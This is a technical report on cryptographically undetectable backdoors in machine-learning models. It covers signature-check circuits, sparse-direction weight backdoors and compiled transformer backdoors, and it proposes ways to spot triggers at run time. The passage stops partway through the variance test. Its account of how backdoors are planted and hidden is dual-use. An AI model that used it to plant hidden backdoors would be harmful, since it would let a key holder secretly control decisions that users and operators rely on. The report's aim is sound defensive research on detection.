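# Do white-box undetectable backdoors stay hidden when the trigger arrives?

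## What white-box undetectability promises, and what it leaves out

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted change that lets anyone with a secret key alter the model's output on inputs of their choosing. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the change. For years, researchers studied backdoors by trial and error. One group would publish a way to hide them, another would publish a detector, and a third would get around the detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead gave a proof. They showed that for certain kinds of model, no efficient inspection can find the backdoor, even with access to every weight, unless a problem that cryptographers believe is hard turns out to be easy.

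The proof of white-box undetectability covers an inspector who has the model but has never seen the backdoor used. Once someone with the key sends an input that triggers the backdoor, the model's owner can examine that input and everything the model computes on it. The proof does not establish whether the backdoor stays hidden at that point, because it concerns only the model.

### The outsourced loan classifier

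Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the threat with a bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse. The bank can check the accuracy itself by running the classifier on applications it has held back and counting the mistakes.

A dishonest Snoogle can pass that check and still control the decisions. It trains the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last few bits of the requested amount, produces an approval. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each customer which bits to change. A customer who wanted 25,000 dollars might ask for 25,013 instead, which wouldn't look odd to the bank.

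The customer's original application is the original input, x, and the altered application is the trigger, x'. The secret Snoogle uses to turn x into x' is the backdoor key, bk. Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training procedure that takes the same kind of data as an honest one and outputs a classifier h̃ together with bk. Activate takes x and bk and outputs an x' that lies within a fixed small distance of x and gets the opposite decision. If the two decisions are +1 and −1, this means h̃(x') = −h̃(x).

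Honestly trained classifiers can also change their decision after a small change to the input. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and anyone with enough patience may find them. So the bank learns little from discovering that some small change flips a decision. Snoogle's advantage is that it alone has a reliable method for flipping the decision on any application it chooses.

### Efficient algorithms and negligible advantage

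Cryptographers define what it means for a backdoored model to "look like" a clean one in terms of a distinguisher, an algorithm that receives a sample from one of two sources and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 on a sample from each source. A detector that flags 53% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.03, while one that flags every model has an advantage of zero.

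Two qualifications make this definition usable. First, the distinguisher must be efficient. It may use randomness, but its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n, which is similar to key length in encryption. Doubling n from 100 to 200 makes an algorithm eight times slower if its running time grows like n³, but about 10³⁰ times slower if it grows like 2ⁿ. Second, the advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not, because a polynomial number of repetitions on fresh samples can amplify it to near-certainty.

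Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. Statistical indistinguishability is stronger because the advantage must be negligible even for distinguishers with unlimited running time. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any distinguisher could achieve.

The two can differ greatly. The lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, use the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is supposed to look random. A toy generator that stretches 10 bits to 20 can produce at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. A distinguisher that tries every seed and outputs 1 when it finds a match will always accept the generator's strings and will accept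 a truly random string with probability at most 1 in 1,024, so its advantage is at least 0.999.

If the generator stretches 128 bits to 256, the same distinguisher has an advantage even closer to 1, but it has to go through 2¹²⁸ seeds, which takes around ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. The generator's output is statistically far from random, but if the generator is a good one, nobody can feasibly distinguish the two.

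The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are hidden in the same way as the 128-bit generator. An inspector with unlimited time would find them, and the proofs rule out detection only by efficient inspectors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that statistical hiding is also possible for a different sort of backdoor.

### Definition 4.6

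The rest of the literature builds on a definition that compares an honest training algorithm, Train, with a backdoor consisting of Backdoor and Activate. For a data distribution D and each value of n, Train outputs a classifier h, and Backdoor outputs a classifier h̃ and its key. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every D, the classifiers h and h̃ are indistinguishable as n grows.

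Goldwasser and colleagues then vary how much of the classifier the distinguisher gets to see.

- White-box undetectability is the strongest variant. The distinguisher A receives a complete description of the classifier (for a neural network, every weight and connection), and for every efficient A the gap |Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.
- Under black-box undetectability A can only submit inputs to the classifier and read the outputs. The bound on the gap is the same.
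- Statistic-access undetectability is weaker again. A learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the classifier's overall error rate, and these may differ by no more than a set ε.

The bank's accuracy check on held-back applications is roughly a test of the third kind. The white-box guarantee covers that check and every other efficient procedure that takes the weights as input, including procedures nobody has invented yet. This breadth sets it apart from the older contest between attacks and detectors. In the white-box constructions, Snoogle runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The guarantee holds even if the bank also gets the training data and those random numbers.

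White-box undetectability is defined relative to Train, so a backdoored model only has to be hard to distinguish from the models that one particular honest procedure produces. If that procedure is odd, this may not mean much. The proofs are also narrower than the warning people usually take from them. The black-box construction works for any classifier, but the white-box proofs in the 2022 paper cover only two families of networks with a single hidden layer of random features.

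White-box undetectability leaves out the trigger, which is the omission that matters most here. Backdoor outputs h̃ and bk, but the distinguisher receives only h̃. The definition names Activate, but the test does not use it. The distinguisher therefore never receives a triggered input x', and the condition does not limit what x' might reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues do give an observer triggers in a separate definition, non-replicability, but that definition concerns whether the observer can make new triggers, not whether the observer can recognise one.

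### Three detection tasks

People who build defences already separate checks on the model from checks on its inputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, distinguishes offline defences, which examine the training set or the weights before deployment and without tight time limits, from online ones, which have to catch malicious inputs while the model runs. *TED++* (2025), which proposes an online detector, compares input-level detection to a firewall around a deployed model. For the theory, it helps to sort the tasks by what the detector has, because a proof that a backdoor stays hidden must account for each further item.

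In model inspection, the setting of Definition 4.6, the detector holds the model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor. The bank is in this position when Snoogle delivers the classifier.

In run-time detection, the detector has the model and one live input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The bank faces this task each time it receives an application. As a distinguishing problem, the task is to tell (h, x), a clean model with an ordinary application, from (h̃, x'), a backdoored model with a trigger.

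The strongest detector also has records, which may include the original input from which the trigger was made, the training data, or a log of past inputs. These are not equally useful, and the original input can be enough to reveal the backdoor key. A customer might file an honest application, get a refusal, and then file a "cleaned" one, leaving the bank with both the original input x and the backdoored input x'. In the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues build for random Fourier features, a simple kind of one-layer network, Activate adds the key bk to the input, so the bank can recover bk by subtracting x from x'. They acknowledge this weakness, noting that someone who observes a single backdoored input can then activate the backdoor on any other input.

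A log of past inputs may give the defender another way to detect the backdoor. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, programmed the same backdoor and tested it for signs of detectability. They point out that the guarantee covers a single snapshot of the model, not inputs or activations collected over time. Each time the key holder uses the backdoor, they add the same fixed shift to an application. If they do this often, to otherwise unrelated applications, the shift could in principle show up in the log. The paper did not try to measure this risk, which presumably depends on how much the defender knows about the applications before they were shifted.

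How useful a log is also depends on how the backdoor entered the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training data. For these backdoors, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's training procedure to recover the rule that separates the two. This argument does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors, because they enter through other channels, such as the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves. Kaneko also grants that access to the weights does not by itself supply a representative set of triggers, which someone has to collect.

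Training data, by contrast, may not help an inspector detect the backdoor. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the inspector already has this data, and the backdoor is still undetectable.

### Why activations add nothing to weights plus input

Much of the practical hope for run-time detection rests on activations, the values a network computes between its input and its output. Mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, tries to flag inputs for which the model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process. The proofs of white-box undetectability already account for access to activations, because anyone who has the network's weights can compute its activations on any input they have.

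Seeing the activations does not help a detector that already has the weights and the input. Together these determine the activations, so anyone who has both can compute the activations by running the model once. If an efficient detector D uses the weights, an input and the activations on that input to achieve a certain advantage, a second detector can take only the weights and the input, compute the activations itself and pass all three to D. The second detector is also efficient and has the same advantage. So if no efficient algorithm can detect a trigger from the weights and the input, none can do so when given the activations as well.

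A white-box defender can reproduce a model's activations even if the model makes random choices as it runs, as language models usually do when they pick the next word. Kaneko addresses a version of this problem by noting that the random numbers come either from a generator whose seed is determined by the weights and the input, or from the environment in which the model runs. The defender can observe both, and using the same random numbers gives the same activations.

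The argument addresses what is possible in principle, not how easy it is in practice. Even if an efficient algorithm could extract a pattern from a billion raw weights and an input, the pattern may be far easier to find in the activations computed from them. A researcher who looks at activations may well succeed where one who examines only the weights fails.

The same reasoning applies on the day of delivery. The bank can run Snoogle's classifier on every application in its archive, record every hidden value and apply any efficient analysis to the result. Together, these steps form one efficient algorithm that takes the model and data the bank already had as input, so white-box undetectability covers them. The archive will almost certainly not contain a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that undetectability requires backdoored inputs to be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data, because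 otherwise the classifier's accuracy would reveal the backdoor. The bank also can't look for triggers with an efficient search that succeeds on backdoored models and fails on clean ones, since such a search would itself be a distinguisher.

So the new ingredient at run time is x'. Snoogle made x' with the key, and made the weights of h̃ with the same key in mind. Two objects that share a secret can each look ordinary alone and still reveal the secret when examined together. For example, a page of a thousand random digits and a copy of it each look random, but anyone who compares them will notice that they match. Proving that each page looks random therefore doesn't prove that the two look unrelated.

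### The easy implication and its converse

If a backdoor survives run-time detection, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell (h, x) from (h̃, x'), then it also survives model inspection. Otherwise, some efficient inspector could tell h from h̃, and a run-time detector could ignore the live input, run that inspector on the model and output its result. The detector would have the same advantage as the inspector.

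This depends on comparing a clean model with a backdoored one. If the bank already assumes the model is backdoored and wants to know only whether today's application is a trigger, it is comparing (h̃, x) with (h̃, x'). The model is the same in both pairs, so discarding the input leaves nothing to tell them apart, and the implication fails. For example, Snoogle could take a backdoor whose triggers are perfectly disguised and write "backdoored" in an unused part of the model file. Inspecting the file would reveal that the model is backdoored, but the bank still couldn't tell which applications were triggers.

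If a backdoor is white-box undetectable and ordinary inputs are easy to obtain, the two comparisons are equivalent. A distinguisher that can draw its own ordinary application x gains nothing from receiving one, so (h, x) and (h̃, x) are as hard to tell apart as h and h̃. Any noticeable difference between (h, x) and (h̃, x') must therefore come from a difference between (h̃, x) and (h̃, x'). The remaining question is whether an efficient algorithm, given the backdoored model, can tell a trigger from an ordinary input.

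The rest of this report depends on the converse question of whether a backdoor that is hidden from every efficient inspection of the model also stays hidden when its trigger arrives. The definition does not settle this. The trigger might plainly match the weights, or the construction might disguise the match as thoroughly as it disguises the backdoor. We therefore have to work out what the trigger reveals in each construction.

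In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center studied run-time detection because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender must judge a model without any particular input. They gave their defender an input to judge, along with the full description of the model. They interpret the 2022 results as applying to a setting where the defender has to extract the trigger from the model, which is much harder than recognising a trigger that someone has just sent. Inspecting the weights does reveal many clumsy backdoors, but it cannot guarantee detection of every backdoor.

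They also had a practical reason. If the attacker can modify the model only once, a defender who can check inputs as they arrive can in effect modify the model afterwards, by adding a filter in front of it. The bank does not need to know at delivery whether Snoogle cheated if it can recognise a cleaned application when one comes in.

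## Backdoors built on a signature check

The first construction in the 2022 paper works on any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and add a circuit that checks every input for a digital signature only the key holder can produce. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a signing key sk, which the signer keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which the signer can publish. Sign takes sk and a message m and outputs a signature σ, a string of bits. Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects. Software companies sign their updates this way, so any phone can check that an update is genuine, but only the company can produce one that passes.

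The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable. An attacker receives vk and can request signatures on any messages it chooses. It wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that it has not already received. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. A new signature on an already signed message therefore counts as a forgery, which will matter for detection. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

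### The construction of Theorem 5.4

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that has no signatures. They split the input's coordinates into n groups and pick a secret string v of n bits, one for each group. The check passes if the number of non-negative coordinates in every group is odd or even according to that group's bit. A given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and Snoogle can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. But the weights contain v, so anyone who reads them can make triggers too. A signature check avoids this because the model only needs to contain vk, which doesn't help anyone sign.

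Theorem 5.4 treats the input as a string of bits in three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The n bits of σ are the place for a signature, y is a single bit that encodes the decision Snoogle wants, and w is everything else. The backdoored model works as follows:

- If Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, then h̃(x) = (−1)^y, which is +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1.
- Otherwise h̃(x) = h(x), the original model's answer.

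The backdoor key is sk. Activate keeps w, sets y to the desired decision, signs the pair (w, y), and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, so the new input is within Euclidean distance √(n + 1) of the original.

The input must have room to hide a signature. Signatures in Ed25519, a common scheme, are 512 bits long, far too long for the last few digits of a loan amount. But if the application includes a scanned payslip, Snoogle can hide the signature in the lowest-order bit of a few hundred pixel values without visibly changing the scan.

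### Two separate guarantees

The theorem guarantees black-box undetectability. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and nobody without sk can efficiently produce one. The bank can therefore query h̃ for as long as it likes and, except with negligible probability, will get the same answers h would give.

The same reasoning gives a second guarantee. No efficient algorithm can find an input on which h̃ and h disagree, even with the full description of h̃ that a bank holding the weights would have. Such an input would contain a forged signature, and the only relevant information in the weights is vk, which every forger is already assumed to have.

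The second guarantee isn't white-box undetectability, because the bank may still be able to see the check. Goldwasser and colleagues say they make no effort to hide it from someone who reads the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as explicit in the weights and easy to find by inspection. A bank that found it would know that Snoogle had cheated and could disconnect the circuit to get the original model back, but it couldn't produce an application that the model gets wrong because of the check.

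Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that might be harder to spot. It uses a signature scheme based on lattice problems, and a network only four layers deep, with both threshold and sine units, can verify the signatures. The researchers think such a network looks more like a naturally trained one, but could not prove it is undetectable.

### The accept bit

When a trigger arrives, the signature check has to accept it, and this reveals the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that anyone with the verification key vk can recognise a valid message-signature pair. They don't develop this into a run-time detector, so the tests described here are inferences from their construction.

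Verification ends in a yes-or-no value, the accept bit. In the lattice version, one unit outputs this bit by computing the AND of many smaller checks. The bit is 1 on every trigger and, except with negligible probability, 0 on ordinary inputs, because otherwise anyone could forge signatures by drawing ordinary inputs until one passed. So a detector that has located this unit can run the model on the live input and read the bit. Its advantage in telling (h̃, x) from (h̃, x') is almost exactly 1, the maximum.

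The bank may be able to catch the triggers without understanding the circuit. It could run the model on its archive of past applications, list every hidden unit that output 0 on all of them, and flag any new application that makes one of those units output something else. The accept unit is almost certain to be on the list, so the bank would flag the triggers.

The false alarms come from other units that did not fire on any archived application. Suppose the archive holds M applications and the new one is an ordinary application from the same distribution. If a unit fires on exactly one of these M + 1 applications, that application is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that a given unit fires on the new application and on none of the archived ones is at most 1/(M + 1). For a network with N hidden units, the false-alarm rate is at most N/(M + 1). With 10,000 units and a million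 archived applications, that is just under 1%.

This test works only if a single unit carries the accept bit. Theorem 5.4 doesn't require such a unit, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes how to hide the check altogether by obfuscating the network.

### The bit-flip test

A bank that can only query the model can't read the accept bit, but it can change one bit of a suspicious application, resubmit it and see whether the decision changes.

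Suppose the application is a trigger, so the backdoored model approves a loan that the original model would have refused. If the bank flips a bit of σ, the result is a new signature on the same message, and if it flips a bit of w or y, the result is the old signature on a new message. Verify rejects in either case unless the bank has happened to produce a forgery. The backdoored model then gives the original model's answer, which is to refuse the loan, assuming that the one-bit change doesn't affect that answer. The bank doesn't need to know where the signature is, because flipping any bit of the input has the same effect.

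In an ordinary approved application, by contrast, changing the lowest-order bit of one pixel in a scanned payslip should almost never turn the approval into a refusal. An application close to the model's decision boundary might be refused after some of these changes, but rarely after all of them. So the bank can flip a few dozen bits, one at a time, and flag the application if the decision changes every time.

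The test can fail if the original model is unusual, such as a classifier that approves whenever the number of 1s in the input is even. Any flip makes this classifier refuse an ordinary application it had approved, so the test wrongly flags that application. A trigger that the classifier would have refused has an odd number of 1s. Any flip makes the number even, so the classifier approves and the test misses the trigger. The test also finds nothing if the original model would have approved the application anyway, but then the backdoor didn't affect the decision.

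For any reasonably stable classifier, the backdoor is black-box undetectable, but someone with only black-box access can recognise its triggers. This answers, for black-box access, the converse question of whether a hidden backdoor can be noticed when its trigger arrives. The white-box question remains open, because a bank with the weights can already find the signature check.

### Making the trigger less fragile

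Snoogle could respond by building a trigger that survives small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss smoothing, a defence that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. They say that slightly modifying the signature construction, using error-correcting codes, would make the backdoor resilient to perturbations much smaller than n. They do not give the modified construction or a proof.

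An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a string so that a decoder can recover it despite a limited number of errors. If Snoogle stores the signature in a code that corrects up to t errors, and the model decodes it before verifying, the bank can flip any t bits of the stored signature without effect.

However, the code protects only what Snoogle writes into the input. The signature also covers all of w, the rest of the application, which is the customer's own data, so flipping one bit of w still makes Verify reject. To avoid this, Snoogle would have to sign only features of w that survive small changes, such as a coarse version of the scan. The bank could then try larger changes, and the outcome would depend on whether triggers or ordinary applications tolerate more change.

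A defender can avoid this contest by comparing the model with a second one. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for language models that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and the main model accepts or rejects it. The method measures how often the main model accepts proposals on clean traffic, then looks for queries with an unusual acceptance rate. A trigger shifts the main model's output away from what a clean draft model predicts. The signal is strong if this shift is larger than the normal mismatch between the two models.

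Error correction would not remove that shift, because the backdoor is meant to change the output. But the comparison would be much less useful to the bank. A loan decision is a single yes or no, and two honestly trained models will sometimes disagree about a borderline customer.

### Non-replicability

The signature construction is also non-replicable, which means that seeing some triggers gives an attacker almost no help in producing new ones. Definition 4.7 compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model. The first can also submit inputs of its choice to Activate and see the triggers it returns. Each attacker tries to find two inputs within the permitted distance of each other that get different decisions, and the first may not reuse a trigger it has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker of the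 second kind whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

The definition compares attackers because many models have adversarial examples anyway, so it can only require that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone find more.

The proof for the signature backdoor relies on signatures being hard to forge. If the first attacker produced a new input with a valid signature, it would have forged that signature, so any pair it finds must work without one. The second attacker can find such a pair too. It generates its own signing and verification keys, puts the new verification key in the model and runs the first attacker on the result. Because it has the new signing key, it can itself answer all of the first attacker's requests to Activate.

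This is an advantage for Snoogle over the random Fourier features backdoor, where one trigger and its original input reveal the key. A bank that has collected a thousand of Snoogle's cleaned applications still can't clean one of its own. But the definition doesn't limit how easily the bank can recognise a trigger.

Non-replicability even makes triggers easier to recognize. Suppose no efficient algorithm can find adversarial examples for an honestly trained model, and suppose a trigger often still worked with one bit flipped. The first attacker could then request a trigger x' for some input x, flip a bit of x', and submit the result with x. The altered trigger would be new, so the attacker would win whenever the altered trigger was within the permitted distance of x. The second attacker could not match this, so the backdoor would be replicable.

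If a backdoor in such a model is non-replicable, flipping a bit must therefore almost always switch it off, which is what the bit-flip test relies on. An error-corrected trigger that survives the test violates Definition 4.7. It might still meet a weaker standard, in which observers can make slight variants of triggers they have seen but can't activate the backdoor on a new application.

### An image classifier with a signature check

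Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the idea for image classification. They placed a verification circuit next to an ordinary neural network. To make a trigger, they wrote a message and its signature into the lowest-order bits of pixels at fixed positions. The message consists of the image's correct label and text chosen by the attacker. A decoder extracts the message and signature from each incoming image, and if the signature is valid, the circuit changes the network's scores so that a wrong class scores highest.

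The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, which is enough to hold an Ed25519 signature but not a Dilithium2 signature. Dilithium2 is designed to resist quantum computers, and its signatures take about 19,000 bits. The larger ImageNet images can hold either kind. Embedding a valid signature in the images reduced accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet.

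When they put the message and signature in the wrong positions, accuracy stayed at the normal level. They report that a single wrong pixel stops the backdoor from working. The bit-flip test exploits this fragility, although they did not use it for detection.

The signature in this design covers only the text and the label, whereas in Theorem 5.4 it covers the entire rest of the input. Because nothing ties the signature to the image, anyone who has seen one trigger could copy its lowest-order bits into another image, and the signature would still be valid. The published design therefore seems to lack the non-replicability that Ngo and colleagues claim.

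A defender with query access can also use the same weakness to test a suspicious image by copying its lowest-order bits into several images that the model normally classifies correctly. If the model then misclassifies nearly all of them, the suspicious image was a trigger.

The check is also slow. Decoding a Dilithium2 signature and message from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needs to classify it. Ngo and colleagues timed the model with the backdoor activated, but their algorithm extracts and verifies a signature for every image, so images without the trigger should be slowed too. A user who knows roughly how fast ResNet-18 should run would probably notice. Black-box undetectability covers the model's outputs but not its running time, so it doesn't rule out this kind of detection.

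Ngo and colleagues claim only that, with black-box access, nobody without the backdoor samples will notice the backdoor. This claim doesn't cover a run-time detector, which by definition has such a sample. They describe black-box access as a strict requirement and leave the white-box setting to future work.

### Cryptographic circuits inside a language model

Ngo and colleagues kept the check outside the network. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) instead compiles cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

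An attacker probably has to write a signature check into the model directly, because training on poisoned examples would not produce one. Kaneko proves that if a rule is too hard to learn from labelled examples, no efficient attacker can install it through poisoned labels, since training the model would amount to learning the rule. Kaneko also tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a rule that depended on 16 secret numbers. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models classified 82–87% of the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. When the rule depended on a single secret position, they classified 86–94% of new examples correctly. Neither rule was a signature check, but the first, like a signature check, depends on a secret that is hard to recover from examples.

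The main claim for the transformer backdoor is that it is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights. This resembles the second guarantee of the signature construction but, as Eggen and colleagues point out, falls short of full white-box undetectability. A defender might discover that the model contains a cryptographic circuit and still be unable to activate it.

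Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) state the result more strongly in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*. They say that efficient algorithms using activation-based interpretability methods, which study a model through its internal values, cannot detect such backdoors. They don't specify whether the algorithm has access to a trigger, which makes a large difference.

It is plausible that the backdoor stays hidden until a trigger arrives, because the defender can record activations only on inputs it can find, and the backdoor is inactive on all of them. Once a trigger arrives, the defender no longer has to search for one, so unelicitability offers no protection. If the compiled circuit ends in a yes-or-no value, as a signature check does, a defender who has located that value can read it when the trigger arrives.

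## Backdoors hidden as a sparse direction in the weights

In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so there is no separate circuit, such as a signature check, for an inspector to look for. In the simpler construction, the weights vary slightly too much along one secret direction, which is the backdoor key. Nobody knows an efficient way to find this direction from the weights alone. But Snoogle makes every trigger by adding it to an application, so each time a customer uses the backdoor, the bank receives a vector close to that direction.

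### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction when only a few of its coordinates are nonzero. The backdoor relies on the detection version of sparse PCA, in which a detector receives m vectors of d numbers each and must decide which of two distributions they came from. The first is N(0, I), where every number is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The second is N(0, I + θssᵀ), where s is a secret vector of length 1 with k nonzero coordinates. In the second distribution, the variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it.

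Anyone who knew s could do this easily by projecting the m vectors onto s and checking whether the variance is 1 or 1 + θ. Without s, the detector has to search a huge number of possible directions. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) describes how much harder this makes detection when k is at most about √m. With unlimited time, a detector can succeed once θ exceeds roughly √(k log d / m). The best polynomial-time algorithms need θ to be about k/√m, which is much larger.

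The larger threshold comes from random error in the estimated covariances. If the nonzero coordinates of s are all ±1/√k, the spike adds a covariance of θ/k (positive or negative) between each pair of them. Estimating a covariance from m vectors gives a random error of about 1/√m, so these pairs stand out only when θ/k is larger than that, which requires m to be larger than about k²/θ². Covariance thresholding discards the small entries of the estimated covariance matrix and runs ordinary PCA on the rest. According to *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026), it needs about k² log d vectors when θ is fixed, which is the same threshold apart from the logarithm.

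If d = 10,000, k = 100, m = 1,000 and θ = 1, the planted covariances are 0.01, which is smaller than the random error of about 0.03. Ordinary PCA does no better, because the sample variance along s is about 2 and other directions can exceed that by chance. With ten times as many coordinates as vectors, the standard formula for random matrices predicts that chance alone produces a direction with a sample variance of about 17.

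### Planted cliques

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to tell two kinds of random graph apart. In the first kind, each pair of N vertices is joined independently with probability 1/2. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and the largest one in such a graph has roughly 2 log₂ N vertices, or at most about 40 when N is a million. The second kind is generated the same way, but then K vertices are chosen at random and all joined to one another.

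Exhaustive search works once K exceeds the natural clique size, but it takes more than polynomial time. The known polynomial-time algorithms need K to be at least on the order of √N (1,000 for a million vertices). Under the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm works when K grows more slowly than √N.

Brennan and Bresler efficiently turn a graph into a set of vectors. If the graph has a planted clique, the vectors have a spike, and otherwise they are close to Gaussian noise. A fast detector for spikes would therefore give a fast detector for cliques. Earlier conversions turned each row of the graph's table of connections into one vector, which lost part of the structure. Brennan and Bresler first convert the table into a covariance matrix, where the clique appears in both the rows and the columns.

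For very sparse spikes, the hardness result holds even if someone finds much better clique algorithms. If cliques are hard to detect only up to size N^α, for some α below 1/2, sparse PCA is still hard right up to the k/√m threshold, as long as k is no larger than about m^(α/3) and d^α.

### The state of the assumptions in 2026

None of the 2026 results surveyed here breaks either assumption. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, give faster algorithms, but only for cliques whose size is a fixed fraction of √N. For a clique of about 0.33√N vertices, they reduce the running time from roughly N³ to roughly N^2.37. They report that after decades of effort nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √N. Cryptographers still build on the conjecture. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture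 for Cryptography* (2026) derives public-key encryption from it and an assumption about noisy linear equations.

*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) improves running times for sparse PCA but still treats the problem as hard, in the worst case and on average. Covariance thresholding remains the best known polynomial-time algorithm, according to *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026).

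Even so, sparse PCA is a weaker foundation than most cryptography uses. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) presents algorithms whose running time rises smoothly as s becomes less sparse. With θ fixed and m proportional to d, the time is roughly exp(k²/d), so the problem is only starting to become hard when k is near √d.

The sparse PCA backdoor also has a weaker guarantee of white-box undetectability. Eggen and colleagues point out that the detector's advantage only has to shrink towards zero, and does not have to be negligible. An advantage of 1/log n would be allowed, for instance. An inspector who received many models from one supplier might be able to combine these small advantages into a large one, which the assumption doesn't rule out.

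### The random ReLU network

The honest training procedure in Appendix A of Goldwasser and colleagues builds a network with one hidden layer of m units. It draws a weight vector gᵢ for each unit from N(0, I). On an input x, each unit computes the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The network averages the m results and outputs +1, an approval, if the average exceeds a threshold τ, which is the only parameter that depends on the training data.

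Snoogle instead picks a secret sparse direction s, draws the weight vectors from N(0, I + θssᵀ), and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The network's m weight vectors are the m vectors of the sparse PCA problem, so an inspector who could tell the two networks apart could also solve sparse PCA.

To make a trigger, Snoogle computes x' = x + λs, where λ sets the size of the change. Each unit then receives ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + λ⟨gᵢ, s⟩, which varies more from unit to unit than ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ alone. This extra variation raises the average ReLU output, which is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average passes τ, and the bank approves the loan. The backdoor can only turn a refusal into an approval.

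The formal claim covers inputs of length 1, and a trigger differs from the input in at most k coordinates. The claim also requires λ > 1/θ. The definition limits θ to at most 1, so λ must be greater than 1, which means Snoogle changes the application by more than the application's own length. This is much larger than the $13 change in the loan example.

The appendix also allows too wide a range of parameters. Its claim that detection is hard covers m proportional to d, k = d^α for α up to 1/2, and θ up to a constant. Suppose d and m are both a million, k is 32 and θ is 1. The weight vectors then have a variance of about 1.03 in each coordinate where s is nonzero. The bank can estimate that variance to within about 0.0014, so it would find the backdoor by checking the coordinates one at a time. By Brennan and Bresler's threshold, θ has to stay below about k/√m, which is 0.03 here.

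Snoogle can stay in the hard range by choosing k close to √m or by making θ smaller. In the earlier example, with d = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 1,000, the threshold is about 3.2, so θ = 1 is below it. But these theorems describe what happens as the sizes grow, so they can't guarantee anything about a particular network.

The very sparse spikes that would stay hidden even if clique algorithms improved are hardly usable. With a million units, k can be at most about 10, so θ can be at most about 0.01, and Snoogle would have to add a vector more than 100 times as long as the application.

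### The variance test

Goldwasser and colleagues do not ask what the bank could learn from a trigger in this network. The test below is not in their paper; it is a calculation from their published definitions. For a live input z, the bank computes

T = (1/m) · Σᵢ ⟨gᵢ, z⟩² / ‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. T estimates the variance of the weight vectors along the direction of z.

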